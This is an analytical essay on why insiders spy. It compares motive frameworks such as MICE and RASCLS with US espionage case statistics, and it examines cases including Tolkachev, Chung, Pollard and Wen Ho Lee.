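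Szabo was promised help for his parents, not threatened with harm to them, so in principle he could have refused and left them no worse off. But he may have suspected that officials who could make their lives easier could also make them harder. He was also paid, so it is unclear whether concern for his parents would have been enough on its own.

The same method could work against people at AI developers. Heuer cited figures from the mid-1990s suggesting that a third of Silicon Valley's engineers were foreign-born, and many engineers today have close relatives in China or other authoritarian states. These facts are a reason to take the danger seriously, but they show only whom a government could threaten. Establishing an actual case would require evidence that officials approached a particular employee or his family, and evidence of what they demanded.

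The prosecution of Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer, does not provide that evidence, because prosecutors gave an account of ambition rather than fear.

Such pressure would be hard for an employer to detect, because the employee need not receive any money or have anything embarrassing in his past. It would also be harder to escape than the blackmail of Vassall. Photographs lose most of their power once the victim has confessed, but an engineer's parents are still in danger after he tells his employer about a threat, and telling may even put them in more danger. If he also expects to lose his job for having relatives abroad, he has little reason to ask for help.

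## The MICE framework and its rivals

Intelligence officers sum up the usual reasons for spying in the acronym MICE, which stands for money, ideology, compromise and ego. John Walker could serve as an example of money, Klaus Fuchs of ideology, John Vassall of compromise and Robert Hanssen of ego, though Hanssen also needed money.

Sources disagree about who invented the acronym MICE. *The Psychology of Espionage* (Charney and Irvin, 2016) suggests that it first appeared in print in the 1988 memoir of Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who defected to the United States in 1979. *Ethics of Human Intelligence Operations* (Petkus, 2010) calls the origin uncertain but cites the intelligence writer Leo Carl, who described MICE as a KGB acronym. ChinaFile credits the FBI. The initials spell a word in English but not in Russian, so even if the KGB used these four categories, someone writing for English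 speakers presumably came up with the acronym.

Levchenko used "ego" fairly narrowly, to mean a desire for challenge, adventure and excitement. Others later stretched the word to cover wounded pride and revenge, which is partly why people often confuse ego with grievance.

### A recruiter's checklist

The Office of Strategic Services, the CIA's wartime predecessor, gave its recruiters a list of advice that ended with a warning, in capitals, not to try to buy people. Burkett writes in *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, published in the CIA's journal in 2013, that the warning lost much of its force in the Cold War. He says an average CIA officer, asked why people spy, would now recite the four words MICE stands for and think of money first. Officers use the list to choose an approach to a possible recruit and to judge people who walk in or defect.

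A recruiter wants to know what might move a particular person, and he can offer cash, flattery and help with a visa all at once without caring which of them worked. Someone explaining the betrayal afterwards has to find out which one mattered. MICE also mixes reasons that a person already has, such as his beliefs, with compromise, which is usually something a recruiter does to him. That mix is sensible in a checklist for recruiters but awkward in a theory of why people volunteer.

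Compromise has a poor reputation even as a recruiting method. CIA trainers discourage coercion because it tends to produce resentful agents who do just enough to avoid punishment. If other services have found the same, this would help explain why coercion seems rare among known American spies.

### Burkett's six levers

Burkett wants CIA officers to replace MICE with RASCLS, a mnemonic for six principles of influence that the psychologist Robert Cialdini drew partly from the methods of salesmen and fundraisers. The letters stand for reciprocation, authority, scarcity, commitment and consistency, liking, and social proof. These are ways for a recruiter to get an agent to act, rather than things the agent wants.

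Reciprocation is the urge to repay a favour. CIA trainees learn to bring food and drink to every meeting, and an officer may begin a relationship by helping someone with a visa. He can also create an obligation without giving anything, by asking for too much and then settling for less. Cialdini doesn't like chocolate, but he once bought two $1 chocolate bars from a Boy Scout who had first tried to sell him a $5 circus ticket and seen him hesitate.

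To use authority, the officer looks and behaves like a senior official or a successful businessman, and hints that he can hire consultants on generous terms. Burkett thinks that authority works best when implicit, and that an officer who threatens to withhold money has already failed. To use scarcity, the officer makes the opportunity seem brief. He might say that his superiors will end the relationship unless they soon see proof that the agent is useful.

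Commitment and consistency work through small steps. The officer first gets his target to agree that their two countries need informal channels, later asks for an internal telephone directory, and then asks for real secrets. Each step makes refusing the next one feel inconsistent. Burkett gives an example from the Korean War, when Chinese interrogators persuaded captured American airmen to admit that life in the United States was not perfect. The interrogators had them write this down, expand on it and defend it, and some of the airmen eventually claimed on film that they had dropped germ bombs. Clyde Conrad similarly asked Roderick Ramsay for small favours before asking for documents.

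Liking is the most familiar method. The officer looks for shared interests, flatters the target and tries to become the one person who really understands him. For social proof, the officer mentions that other agents have smuggled out documents in the same way, or reminds a nervous recruit of well-known spies who made the same choice.

Burkett applies this to Aldrich Ames. He quotes the memoir of Victor Cherkashin, the KGB's counterintelligence chief in Washington, who says he told Ames that the KGB could not protect him without knowing who might inform on him. Ames then wrote out a list of names. Ames said the KGB had not asked for them, and Cherkashin had an obvious reason to make his own skill sound decisive. Even if Cherkashin's version is right, it explains only what Ames did after he went to the embassy on his own initiative.

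RASCLS is therefore mainly a theory of how handlers influence agents. It can help explain how a small betrayal becomes a large one, but it explains little about volunteers who have not yet met a handler. Burkett also holds that people everywhere respond to these forms of influence, so RASCLS cannot explain why one insider gives in and his colleague reports the approach.

### Private failure

The psychiatrist David Charney worked with the defence teams of three captured spies, including Hanssen. He concluded that the decision to spy comes from "an intolerable sense of personal failure, as privately defined by that person", and that the spy takes drastic action to feel worth something again. Charney divides the spy's life into ten stages, from early experiences that make the person vulnerable, through a crisis, recruitment, remorse and the active career, to brooding in a prison cell. He thinks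 a spy might turn himself in at certain stages if the authorities offered the right terms.

His colleague Irvin argues that money and ideology are only vehicles for the spy's desire to feel successful, righteous or superior. Having a creed or a buyer doesn't by itself make someone spy, he writes, just as having a car doesn't make someone speed. Irvin makes an exception for coercion, since being blackmailed into spying doesn't raise a spy's self-esteem.

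The analogy is weaker than it looks because a car gives someone only the opportunity to speed, while a belief can give him a reason to spy. Communism gave Fuchs a reason, even if he also needed to feel better about himself.

Irvin also points out that if money or ideology were enough, spying would be common. The same objection applies to a sense of failure, since most people feel they have failed at something and few become spies. Irvin recognizes this problem but leaves it for future research. The theory is also hard to test because it refers to failure "as privately defined". Theodore Hall was leading a team at Los Alamos while still a teenager, which does not look like failure. But a supporter of the theory can always say that Hall had failed by some standard of his own. Without evidence of how he felt before the betrayal, that claim can't be disproved.

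Evidence of that kind of distress sometimes exists, though it usually comes late. Jim Nicholson, a CIA officer, had a successful career and a middle-class life when he volunteered to spy for Russia in 1994. But Wilder reports that Nicholson felt humiliated because he had no savings and couldn't give his children a richer life. He later wrote from prison that greed had never motivated him and that he had acted because his children and his future were under threat. Charney's theory fits him well, but so does a financial motive, since enough money would have solved the problem as he saw it.

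### Personality, crisis and opportunity

Wilder uses Nicholson to illustrate a different scheme, in which she argues that espionage requires a flawed personality, a personal crisis and an easy opportunity. She describes three main personality types. Psychopaths exploit others without remorse and enjoy taking risks. Narcissists think they deserve more than they get and look for someone to blame. Immature people act on fantasies and are often shocked by the results. Some spies, including Hanssen, show traits of more than one type.

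The three conditions reinforce one another. Someone with a difficult personality tends to lose jobs and quarrel with his family, so he has more crises than most people. A crisis narrows his attention to the immediate problem, which makes prison seem remote. A recruiter who notices this may deliberately make the crisis worse.

Wilder's scheme is better than MICE at explaining timing. Debt or vanity can last for decades, but a crisis may explain why someone acted in a particular month. The scheme is less helpful in explaining why that person chose to betray secrets, since someone in crisis could drink, resign or embezzle instead. Explaining that choice still requires asking what the person hoped to gain. Wilder also limits her account to people who spy mainly out of self-interest, excluding those she calls altruistic or self-sacrificing, so anyone using the scheme must first judge the spy's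 motive.

### What spies said in prison

Much of the evidence behind these psychological accounts comes from Project Slammer, a study by American intelligence agencies that Wilder says began in 1983. Its part-time researchers interviewed convicted spies for hours in prison, gave them psychological tests and talked to people who had known them. They saw about 30 spies at first and eventually more than 40. The project's director worried that journalists and other amateur interviewers would spoil his subjects. The Intelligence Community Staff's *Project Slammer* (1988), an internal memo, records that he wanted "a subtle control" over who else could talk to them.

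The Intelligence Community Staff's *Project SLAMMER Interim Report* (1990) covers only men, most of whom had volunteered. When they began spying, they saw themselves as special and deserving, but stuck in an unsatisfactory situation with fewer and fewer ways out. Spying came to seem reasonable to them, even victimless. The ease of getting past security encouraged them further, because they reasoned that the government would have guarded the information better if it really mattered.

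They were anxious when they first met a foreign intelligence officer, but the work soon became more bearable. Later some grew tired of the strain. A few considered offering themselves to their own government as double agents, and others wanted to confess, but they did not know how to approach the authorities without risking severe punishment. They felt remorse only after their arrest, and then mostly about their own stress and the pain they had caused their families.

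These findings bear more on inhibitions than on motives. Believing that nobody gets hurt removes a reason not to spy, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to spy. The reported findings also include no comparison group, and plenty of honest officials probably feel special, deserving and badly treated. The men were speaking after conviction, when they had the usual reasons to slant their accounts.

The interim report says that the subjects "almost invariably" thought of espionage only after they had reached a position of trust, which suggests that checks during employment matter at least as much as screening at the start. Ana Montes, whom Cuba recruited before she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency, is an important exception, but she had not yet been caught when the report came out.

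### Adolf Tolkachev

In January 1977 Adolf Tolkachev, an engineer who worked on radar for Soviet military aircraft, approached the CIA's Moscow chief at a petrol station and left a note on his car seat asking to meet an American official. CIA headquarters feared a KGB trap and did not reply. Tolkachev made six more approaches over the next 14 months, and once stood at a bus stop holding two pieces of plywood that showed the last digits of his telephone number.

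The CIA finally called Tolkachev in March 1978 and met him on New Year's Day 1979. *Tolkachev, A Worthy Successor to Penkovsky* (Royden, 2003) draws on the agency's files to describe what he handed over, including hundreds of rolls of film. American military analysts said the information had saved up to five years of research and development. The KGB arrested him in 1985, and the Soviet authorities executed him the next year.

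Tolkachev called himself "a dissident at heart". In a note of April 1979 he said that the writer Alexander Solzhenitsyn and the physicist Andrei Sakharov had influenced him. He had thought of mailing out leaflets but decided it would be useless, and contact with dissidents was too dangerous for someone with a top secret clearance. He also told a CIA officer that the Soviet state's treatment of his wife's parents was a key reason. Her mother had been executed in 1938, and her father had spent years in a labour camp.

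In the same note he wrote that he would not have gone to the Chinese embassy "for any sum of money", but also "I am not an altruist alone." He cared about payment more as a measure of his work's importance than for the money itself. He asked for tens of thousands of roubles for what he had already supplied. When the CIA approved the equivalent of almost $100,000, he replied that when he said "six figures" he had meant six zeroes. In December 1979 he admitted that this was unrealistic and said he had wanted proper recognition. He took more than 100,000 roubles, said he did not really need them, and asked for no money at the next meeting.

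In May 1980 the two sides agreed on a salary equal to the American president's for 1979, with increases in later years. Most of the money was held for him in the West. He considered giving some of it to the families of persecuted dissidents. But in 1982 he complained that the CIA was converting the interest he earned into roubles at the official rate, when the black-market rate would have given him more than four times as much.

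Tolkachev fits three MICE categories at once, ideology, money and ego. All three labels are reasonable, but they don't show how the motives fitted together. He made all seven approaches and sent useful intelligence before the CIA first paid him, so he would probably have started without a salary. It is harder to say whether he would have carried on for years without one. His own account deserves some caution, because he was writing to the people paying him, and Burkett says that believers are the only agents most CIA officers truly respect. His 14 months of unpaid persistence are better evidence of his motives than anything he wrote.

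RASCLS fits Tolkachev's later years better. The CIA gave him rock music and drawing materials for his son, which a recruiter would call reciprocation, and he described his choice as a course that "does not permit one to move backward", which sounds like commitment. But no officer tried to influence him before he volunteered, and he spent more than a year trying to persuade the CIA to accept him.

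Charney's theory fits Tolkachev only if we treat his anger at an unjust state as shame about himself. Tolkachev earned almost three times the average Soviet salary, and nothing in his notes suggests that he thought he had failed in his career or his marriage. Charney might see a sense of moral failure in the "inner worm" that Tolkachev said was tormenting him, or in the leaflets he never sent, and that reading may be right.

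It is unclear whether Wilder's scheme even covers someone who was "not an altruist alone". If it does, he is an odd case. He said he had decided to act five or six years before 1979 but waited because of his son, which does not look like the tunnel vision of a man in crisis. CIA handwriting analysts judged him reasonably well adjusted, though handwriting is poor evidence of personality. Opportunity fits only in part. He had the documents and lived 400 metres from the American embassy, but it was hard to find a buyer who would talk to him.

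Project Slammer's picture of narrowing options fits Adolf Tolkachev surprisingly well, though its subjects were Americans who had betrayed their own country and he was a Soviet citizen spying for the United States. He ruled out leaflets, then the dissidents, and was left with espionage. But he did not share the Slammer subjects' hope of escaping punishment. He repeatedly asked for a suicide pill, and during a security scare in 1983 he kept one under his tongue whenever his boss called him in.

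### What MICE is good for

Writers who use MICE can disagree about even a well-documented spy. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence colonel, spied for the CIA and MI6 in the early 1960s. Burkett lists him among the ideological spies. Petkus calls him an outstanding example of ego, because his career had stalled over his father's service in the anti-communist White army, and because he asked his handlers for a general's commission and a photograph of himself in American uniform. The categories overlap so much that Charney and Irvin think everything except coercion could come under ego. They also warn that people using the list may be tempted to trim the facts to fit a label, as when someone explains Ames's spying by greed alone.

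MICE also cannot pick out future spies, because nearly everyone wants money, holds some beliefs and has some pride. The small number of spies makes this problem worse. Wilder reports that about 1.2 million top secret clearances were active in the United States in 2015. Suppose 20 of the holders were spies, and a test caught 99% of spies while wrongly flagging only 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 12,000 honest people and probably all 20 spies, so only about one suspect in 600 would be guilty. Asking about debts or a large ego would be far less accurate.

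This arithmetic is an equally strong objection to the rival schemes, and a defender of MICE can reply that it organises a first assessment and that nobody designed it to make predictions. An investigator who runs through its four words will remember to consider a suspect's finances, politics, secrets and pride before settling on a theory. Petkus, who uses the list himself, accepts that it is incomplete and that motives mix. The defence is a good one as long as investigators use the list only to begin an inquiry.

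The four MICE categories are not an adequate explanation of why someone spied. An officer who wrongly assumes that a committed agent is motivated by money may cut his pay to discipline him, and Burkett quotes a veteran case officer who had often seen this lead to unreliable information. Researchers who count spies by motive also lose information if they can record only one motive for each spy. For Tolkachev, they would have to ignore either his unpaid approaches or his year of bargaining over pay.

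## What the case counts show about the shift

Case counts can be used to check two claims in the usual account of why insiders betray secrets: that money replaced belief as the main motive during the Cold War, and that people recruited by foreign states have since replaced volunteers. The fullest public counts come from PERSEREC, a research centre that the US Defense Department set up in 1986 after the exposure of John Walker's spy ring. Its reports covered 117 people in 1992, 150 in 2002, 173 in 2008 and 209 in 2017, all Americans who had spied against their own country or tried to.

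### How the researchers coded motives

Wood and Wiskoff (1992), in *Americans Who Spied Against Their Country Since World War II*, built the first version from newspapers, magazines, biographies and other researchers' summaries of cases. They included anyone convicted of espionage or attempted espionage. They also included people who defected, killed themselves or received immunity, if there was clear evidence against them. They left out people who kept classified papers but showed no sign of wanting to pass them on. By 2008 the centre was also counting people charged as unregistered foreign agents, if there was evidence that they had gathered information for a foreign government.

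Coders then gave each person one or more motives from a short list: money, ideology, coercion, disgruntlement, thrills and ingratiation, which means spying to please or help somebody. The later reports added recognition, the wish to have one's talents noticed and rewarded, and replaced "ideology" with "divided loyalties", a commitment to another country or cause that a person puts before the United States.

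If someone had several motives, the coders ranked them, which Herbig calls a subjective judgement in her 2017 report. For Tai Shen Kuo, a Louisiana businessman who obtained military secrets for China from American officials, she ranks money first, loyalty to China second and thrills third. Another coder might have reversed the first two.

The centre's figures on greed and debt show how much such judgements can vary. Of the 78 people who wanted money, Wood and Wiskoff judged that 57 were motivated by greed, 16 by debt and five by both. Herbig's *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (2008) found greed in only 6% to 11% of cases and debt in about a third. Many of the same people are in both counts. The definitions may have changed, but the two reports give very different impressions of why people sell secrets.

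### Belief gave way to money by the 1950s

Wood and Wiskoff's count is the only one of the four that covers 1945 and 1946, and it includes the Rosenberg ring. The table gives the number of people who had each motive, so a person with two motives is counted twice.

| Began spying | People | Money | Ideology | Disgruntlement or revenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1949 | 14 | 3 | 12 | 0 |
| 1950s | 12 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
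| 1960s | 19 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| 1970s | 24 | 17 | 3 | 4 |
| 1980–1990 | 48 | 42 | 1 | 7 |

Of the 14 people who began spying in the late 1940s, 12 acted at least partly from ideology. Of the 12 who began in the 1950s, only two did, while six wanted money. Most of the shift from belief to money therefore happened some 30 years before the "Year of the Spy".

The numbers are small, and some of the 12 early believers were not independent cases, because members of the Rosenberg ring had recruited one another. But the table probably understates the change. *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002) reports that the codenames of some 350 cooperating Americans appear in wartime Soviet cables, and that most of the well-placed Americans who drifted into Soviet service in the 1930s belonged to the Communist Party or had links to it. Most of these people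 are missing from the table because they began before 1945 or never faced charges.

Herbig and Wiskoff moved the wartime cases into a separate database and started their own count in 1947 to concentrate on the Cold War. That was reasonable for their purpose, but it removed most of the atomic spies from the count. Readers who start with the later reports will find that money is already the most common motive and may conclude that it always was.

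Decisions about whom to prosecute also shaped the record. From 1954 a secret agreement let the CIA decide whether to refer its own employees to the Justice Department. The government often preferred to remove spies quietly because a trial might expose secrets. Herbig and Wiskoff found that ten of the 22 people in the database for 1950 to 1965 were serving in the military and only five were civilians from the National Security Agency or the State Department. President Ford ended the agreement in 1976, and the Carter administration began to prosecute spies aggressively the next year. New laws in 1978 and 1980 made trials less risky by creating a secret court to approve surveillance and letting judges protect classified evidence.

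The early Cold War record is made up largely of soldiers, so it may overstate how often spies in that period acted for money. In Wood and Wiskoff's count, 48 of the 61 military spies wanted money, compared with 30 of the 56 civilians. Part of that gap comes from the people who spied out of belief in the 1940s, who were mostly civilians. The record also leaves out the motives of people the government quietly removed, which nobody outside the government knows.

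The 1980s peak has a different problem, because FBI agents watched embassies and posed as Soviet officers, which made young servicemen with something to sell easy to catch. Of the 48 people who began in that decade, the authorities caught 28 on their first attempt. Across all decades, they caught 35 people on a first attempt, of whom 31 wanted money and one acted from ideology.

If all 28 people caught in the 1980s before passing anything on wanted money, then so did 14 of the 20 who did pass something on. That is 70%, about the same as the figure for everyone who began in the 1970s. The jump in money as a motive in the 1980s may therefore reflect a wave of inept sellers rather than a change among the spies who passed secrets on.

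Two other American counts, both from 1988, gave similar results. According to Wood and Wiskoff, the Defense Intelligence Agency found that 63% of 54 spies with links to the Defense Department had acted for money, and Sandia National Laboratories found that greed was a motive in 66% of its cases. Both counts included many of the people in PERSEREC's database, so they add little independent support. Sandia's 111 cases included some of espionage against American allies, but 92 were prosecutions of Americans. None of these figures is a good guide to Britain or the rest of Europe.

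### Did money matter less after 1990?

Money made up 41% of the motives coded in Herbig's 2017 report for people who began spying between 1947 and 1979, 45% for those who began in the 1980s and 28% for those who began between 1990 and 2015. Divided loyalties came second in the most recent group, at 22%. The report's summary incorrectly describes these percentages as shares of people. The drop in money's share of motives does not necessarily mean that money motivated a much smaller share of people.

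The coders recorded about 1.5 motives per person in the earliest group and two in the latest. That increase can lower a motive's share of all recorded motives even if the motive is just as common. If every spy wanted money and the coders recorded only that motive, money's share would be 100%. If they recorded a second motive for each spy, money's share would fall to 50%, even though the spies wanted money just as much.

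Dividing Herbig's counts by the number of people in each group gives these figures:

| Motive | 1947–1979 (68 people) | 1980–1989 (74 people) | 1990–2015 (67 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 41 (60%) | 58 (78%) | 37 (55%) |
| Divided loyalties | 17 (25%) | 18 (24%) | 30 (45%) |
| Disgruntlement | 17 (25%) | 22 (30%) | 20 (30%) |
| Ingratiation | 6 (9%) | 12 (16%) | 22 (33%) |
| Recognition or ego | 2 (3%) | 7 (9%) | 18 (27%) |
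| Thrills | 10 (15%) | 10 (14%) | 5 (7%) |
| Coercion | 7 (10%) | 2 (3%) | 2 (3%) |

By this measure, money as a motive fell from its peak in the 1980s to slightly below its early Cold War level, but it was still the most common motive. The number who spied only for money fell much further, from 20 in the earliest group and 26 in the 1980s to seven after 1990. Most recent spies who wanted money also had another motive.

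Ingratiation and recognition grew fastest among the motives. People may have begun to spy more often to please a friend or advance a career. But the coders may also have found more motives because recent press coverage and court records gave them more information.

Herbig also counted each person's sole or main motive. In the 1980s, it was money for 47 people and divided loyalties for 13. After 1990, the counts were 25 and 24. If the coders had ranked divided loyalties above money for one more person, the order would have been reversed.

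Whether people were paid is weak evidence of their motives. Of the 50 people in the latest group whose payment is known, 34 (68%) received nothing, but some had hoped to be paid. Across all three groups, 94 people went unpaid, and the authorities caught 46 of these before they could deliver anything. Only 24 acted from ideology or divided loyalties and did not seek payment. In 2008, Herbig looked separately at the 11 people who had begun spying since 2000 and found that none appeared to have been paid, though five had wanted money.

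Money may have declined as a motive partly because spies lost their main customer. In the 1980s the Soviet Union was the actual or intended recipient in 39 of 80 cases where someone passed or tried to pass information. After 1990 Russia accounted for nine of 77, while cases with Asian recipients rose from ten to 22 and those with Middle Eastern recipients from three to 15. Nobody who began spying after 1990 is known to have made $1 million from it, as John Walker and Aldrich Ames did.

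### Why the 2008 and 2017 reports differ

The 2008 report gave a much stronger impression that loyalty had replaced money. Herbig found that divided loyalties were the sole or main motive for 17 of the 37 people who had begun spying since 1990, and money for only ten. Her summary gives the shares as 57% and 7%, but these cover only the 14 people with a single motive, so each person counts for about seven percentage points.

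By 2017 the group had grown from 37 people to 67. Money was the sole or main motive for 15 more people than before, and divided loyalties for seven more. The later report also covers a wider mix of offences, because prosecutors had brought more cases over leaks, illegal exports and work as an unregistered foreign agent. In the latest group, 15 of the 67 people had committed only offences outside classic espionage, compared with four in each of the earlier groups.

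Herbig thinks this wider mix increased the number of people with divided loyalties, so it cannot easily explain why money caught up as a motive. Late discoveries explain it better. The FBI arrested Kuo and two of his sources, Gregg Bergersen and James Fondren, in 2008 and 2009, too late for the earlier report. All three began spying after 1990, or probably did, and Herbig gives money as the main motive of each.

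The wider mix of offences casts some doubt on the rise in divided loyalties. If all 15 people outside classic espionage had acted mainly from divided loyalties, only nine of the other 52 (17%) would have done so, no higher than in the earlier groups. The true share is probably higher, because some of the 15 were illegal exporters who presumably wanted a profit. But Herbig's tables do not break motives down by offence, so it is unclear how much of the rise would remain without those 15.

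The rise in divided loyalties does not mean that communist spies like Klaus Fuchs had returned. The category also covers supporters of al-Qaeda and people who wanted to help a friendly country such as Israel. In 2008 Herbig counted five communists among the 37 people who had begun spying since 1990, or 14%, the same share as before 1980. All five had spied for Cuba or North Korea. Most of the others with divided loyalties were attached to a country or to some other cause. Of the 30 people with this motive in the 2017 report, 13 were born in the United States, so the motive was not limited to immigrants.

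### Volunteers did not give way to recruits

These counts do not support the claim that recruits replaced volunteers. If anything, the share of volunteers grew. Wood and Wiskoff found that foreign intelligence services had recruited eight of the 12 people who began spying in the 1950s, but only four of the 48 who began in the 1980s. In Herbig's 2017 report, volunteers made up 51% of the earliest group, 64% of the 1980s group and 59% of the latest.

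Foreign services, rather than friends or relatives, recruited 39% of the earliest group, 20% of the 1980s group and 24% of the latest group. The last two figures fit Heuer's broader count, in which about 75% were volunteers.

Volunteers were also more likely than recruits to want money. Money was a motive for 56 of the 73 volunteers in Wood and Wiskoff's count (77%), compared with 14 of the 26 people recruited by foreign services (54%) and seven of the 17 recruited by family or friends (41%). This makes sense, because a recruiter can seek out believers or put pressure on someone, while a volunteer needs his own reason to approach a foreign government. The rise in volunteering up to the 1980s was therefore partly the same trend as the rise in the money motive. After 1990, volunteering fell only slightly, but money became a much less common motive.

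The counts probably exaggerate the share of volunteers, because volunteers are easier to catch. The authorities stopped 44% of them before they could pass anything on, compared with 4% of the people recruited by foreign services. Recruits may therefore take longer to discover. In 1992, 79% of the people known to have begun in the 1980s were volunteers (38 of 48). By 2017, researchers knew of 74 people who had begun in that decade, and the share had fallen to 64%. Some of that fall may come from the wider range of offences counted, but the share for people who began after 1990 could also fall as more cases are discovered.

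The counts are a poor test of the idea that states now win over experts with jobs, laboratories and grants. Openly accepting a post abroad is not espionage, so it would not put a scientist in the database. Even thefts of company secrets are almost absent. Herbig lists only one of the 209 people under economic espionage, and that person began before 1980. Her data end in 2015, before the recent AI theft cases.

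## National loyalty, and suspicion based on origin

Divided loyalties are attachments to another country that compete with loyalty to one's own country or employer. They made up 22% of the motives in Herbig's latest group of spies. Herbig also includes attachments to causes, so she counts Kendall Myers, who believed in the Cuban revolution, under divided loyalties, while War on the Rocks' *The Big Breach* calls him an ideological spy. We can distinguish national loyalty from ideology by asking whether the spy would still help the favoured country if it abandoned its doctrine, as a patriot would.

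Ancestry is not itself a motive for stealing secrets. It can make attachment to a foreign state more likely and can attract a recruiter, but many emigrants feel nothing for the state they left, and some left because they hated it.

Of the 23 naturalised Americans in Herbig's latest group of spies, 17 had divided loyalties, compared with 13 of the 44 born in the United States. These figures help explain why some naturalised citizens spy, but they don't show how likely a naturalised citizen is to spy. To estimate that, we would also need to know how many naturalised citizens had access to secrets and never betrayed them. American-born spies can have foreign ties too, and the number with cultural ties abroad rose from one in Herbig's earliest group to 14 in the latest.

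### Dongfan Chung and Chi Mak

Dongfan Chung, an engineer at Rockwell and then Boeing, spent most of his career analysing stress on the front section of the space shuttle. According to *The PLAʼs Unlikely Wingman* (Binder and Northrop, 2020), he came from north-eastern China, but his family fled to Taiwan during the civil war, when he was ten. He moved to the United States in the 1960s and became a citizen in 1972.

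The best evidence of Chung's motive is in his letters. In 1979 he sent engineering course materials to a professor in Harbin and said he wished to contribute to China's "Four Modernizations", a state plan that covered industry, agriculture, defence and science. In 1985 a manager at a Chinese state aviation company asked him about aircraft and helicopters. Chung also offered information on the space shuttle, though he acknowledged that it was secret. *United States v. Chung* (Graber, 2011), the appeals court's opinion, also describes letters from Gu Weihao, a Chinese aviation official. In 1987 Gu offered to pay for a trip to Guangzhou and suggested cover stories for it. He also praised Chung, who had been an American citizen for 15 years, and his wife for "dedicating yourselves to the service of your country", meaning China.

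Gu was appealing to a feeling Chung had expressed eight years earlier. The opinion mentions travel expenses but no salary. Chung was probably attached to China rather than to communism, since his family had fled the civil war that brought the communists to power.

In September 2006 federal agents found more than 300,000 pages of company documents in Chung's home, most of them in binders under the house. Chung said he was writing a book. The trial judge did not believe him and found in *U.S. v. Chung* (C.D. Cal. 2009) that he had been a Chinese agent for over 30 years. There was less evidence about his last years of work. No direct proof showed that he delivered anything on his trip to China in December 2003, and the economic espionage counts were based on six documents. He was the first person convicted of economic espionage at trial, and he died in prison in 2020.

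Investigators found Chung through Chi Mak, another Chinese-born American citizen, who worked on naval propulsion for a defence contractor. Chi Mak had received lists of the technology China wanted, including submarine research. According to the Department of Justice's *Chinese Agent Sentenced to Over 24 Years in Prison* (2008), he and his wife copied information onto disks for his brother, and his nephew encrypted it. Agents arrested the brother at Los Angeles airport in October 2005, with an encrypted disk hidden in his luggage. A jury convicted Chi Mak of export offences, acting as an unregistered foreign agent and lying to investigators, but prosecutors did not charge him with economic espionage.

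His motive is harder to establish. Herbig calls him a sleeper agent who had passed information to China for decades. If Chinese intelligence sent him to America for that purpose, he had his orders before he was hired, and he resembles George Koval, the Soviet officer who joined the bomb project, more than he resembles Chung.

### Jonathan Pollard and Ben-Ami Kadish

Jonathan Pollard, an American naval intelligence analyst, spied for Israel in 1984 and 1985 after offering his services to an Israeli air force officer. His handlers mainly wanted American intelligence on Arab states and Soviet military aid to them. In Paris in November 1984, the handlers agreed to pay him $1,500 a month. Pollard said he had acted to protect Israel, but he continued to accept the payments.

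Yosef Yagur, one of Jonathan Pollard's handlers, had another source who apparently took no payment. Ben-Ami Kadish, an engineer at an army weapons centre in New Jersey, was born in Connecticut but grew up in British Palestine and had fought for Israeli independence. From 1979 to 1985 he took home about 150 classified documents for Yagur to photograph, some of them on nuclear weapons. At his sentencing in 2009 he said he had thought he was helping Israel "without harming the United States". Herbig mentions hints that someone quietly supported him after he retired, but she found no payment for the spying.

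Kadish's case shows that loyalty to Israel could be enough to make some people pass on secrets. It was probably enough to start Pollard too, since he handed over his first documents before the Paris meeting. It is less clear whether he would have continued for another year without a salary. Pollard served 30 years in prison, later moved to Israel, and joined a political party there in August 2026 (Azulay, 2026, *Former spy Jonathan Pollard enters Israeli politics*). His later life fits his account of his motives, but it is weak evidence of what they were in 1984, because by the time he moved there, Israel was the country most likely to welcome him.

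### Wen Ho Lee

Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American citizen, wrote computer codes for nuclear weapons design at Los Alamos. In 1995 American officials concluded from a Chinese document that China had obtained classified information about the W-88, an advanced American warhead. The Department of Energy, which owned the laboratory, began an inquiry. In its May 1996 report, the department described Lee as the only person identified who had the opportunity, motivation and legitimate access to have passed on the information. Within two days the FBI opened a full investigation of only Lee and his wife, Sylvia.

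A later Justice Department review, in a chapter called *The Department of Energy's Administrative Inquiry*, agreed that Lee was a reasonable person to investigate. He had visited China twice and met nuclear scientists there, he had access to relevant secrets, and the FBI already had a preliminary inquiry open on him. But the review concluded that he should never have been the only suspect. The Energy Department's inquiry should have identified several, but it became "a funnel". The investigators had ruled out an entire national laboratory because of a misunderstanding. An FBI supervisor who read their report called it "a piece of junk" and thought there could be 300 suspects.

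Robert Vrooman, a former counterintelligence officer at Los Alamos, said investigators had singled Lee out because of his ethnicity. A June 1995 investigative plan had proposed starting with American citizens "of Chinese heritage", on the grounds that China preferred to recruit ethnic Chinese. According to the review, nobody carried out this proposal, and investigators instead collected names based on access, travel to China and contact with Chinese visitors. The review found no evidence of racial bias.

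That may be accurate about how they collected the names. But a search based on travel and contacts is more likely to pick out people who have family in China or speak Chinese. An investigator who expects China to recruit ethnic Chinese may also find an ethnic Chinese person on the list more suspicious than the others, even if he never sorts the files by race.

The laboratory fired Lee in March 1999, after press reports about the case. That December a grand jury indicted him on 59 counts of mishandling nuclear information, but none of espionage. Thirty-nine of the counts carried a possible life sentence. Prosecutors persuaded Judge James Parker that Lee was too dangerous to release on any conditions. He was held in solitary confinement, except for one hour a week with his family.

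By August 2000 Parker had seen fuller information and ordered Lee's release, but the government appealed. On 13 September, after 278 days in custody, Lee pleaded guilty to one count. He admitted using an unsecured computer in 1994 to download a national defence file onto a tape, and knowingly keeping the tape where he was not allowed to have it. Prosecutors dropped the other 58 counts. Lee swore that he had never given the tapes to anyone or intended to, and agreed to explain under oath what had happened to seven of them.

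The U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico's *Transcript of Proceedings* (2000) contains Parker's closing remarks. He told Lee that his crime was serious and that 278 days was not an unjust sentence for it. But he called Lee's conditions before trial "demeaning, unnecessarily punitive", and said that senior officials had led him astray and embarrassed the whole country. "I sincerely apologize to you, Dr. Lee," he said. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Clinton Criticizes Justice Dept. Over Wen Ho Lee Case*, Attorney General Janet Reno, who had approved the most serious charges, told reporters that she was not embarrassed.

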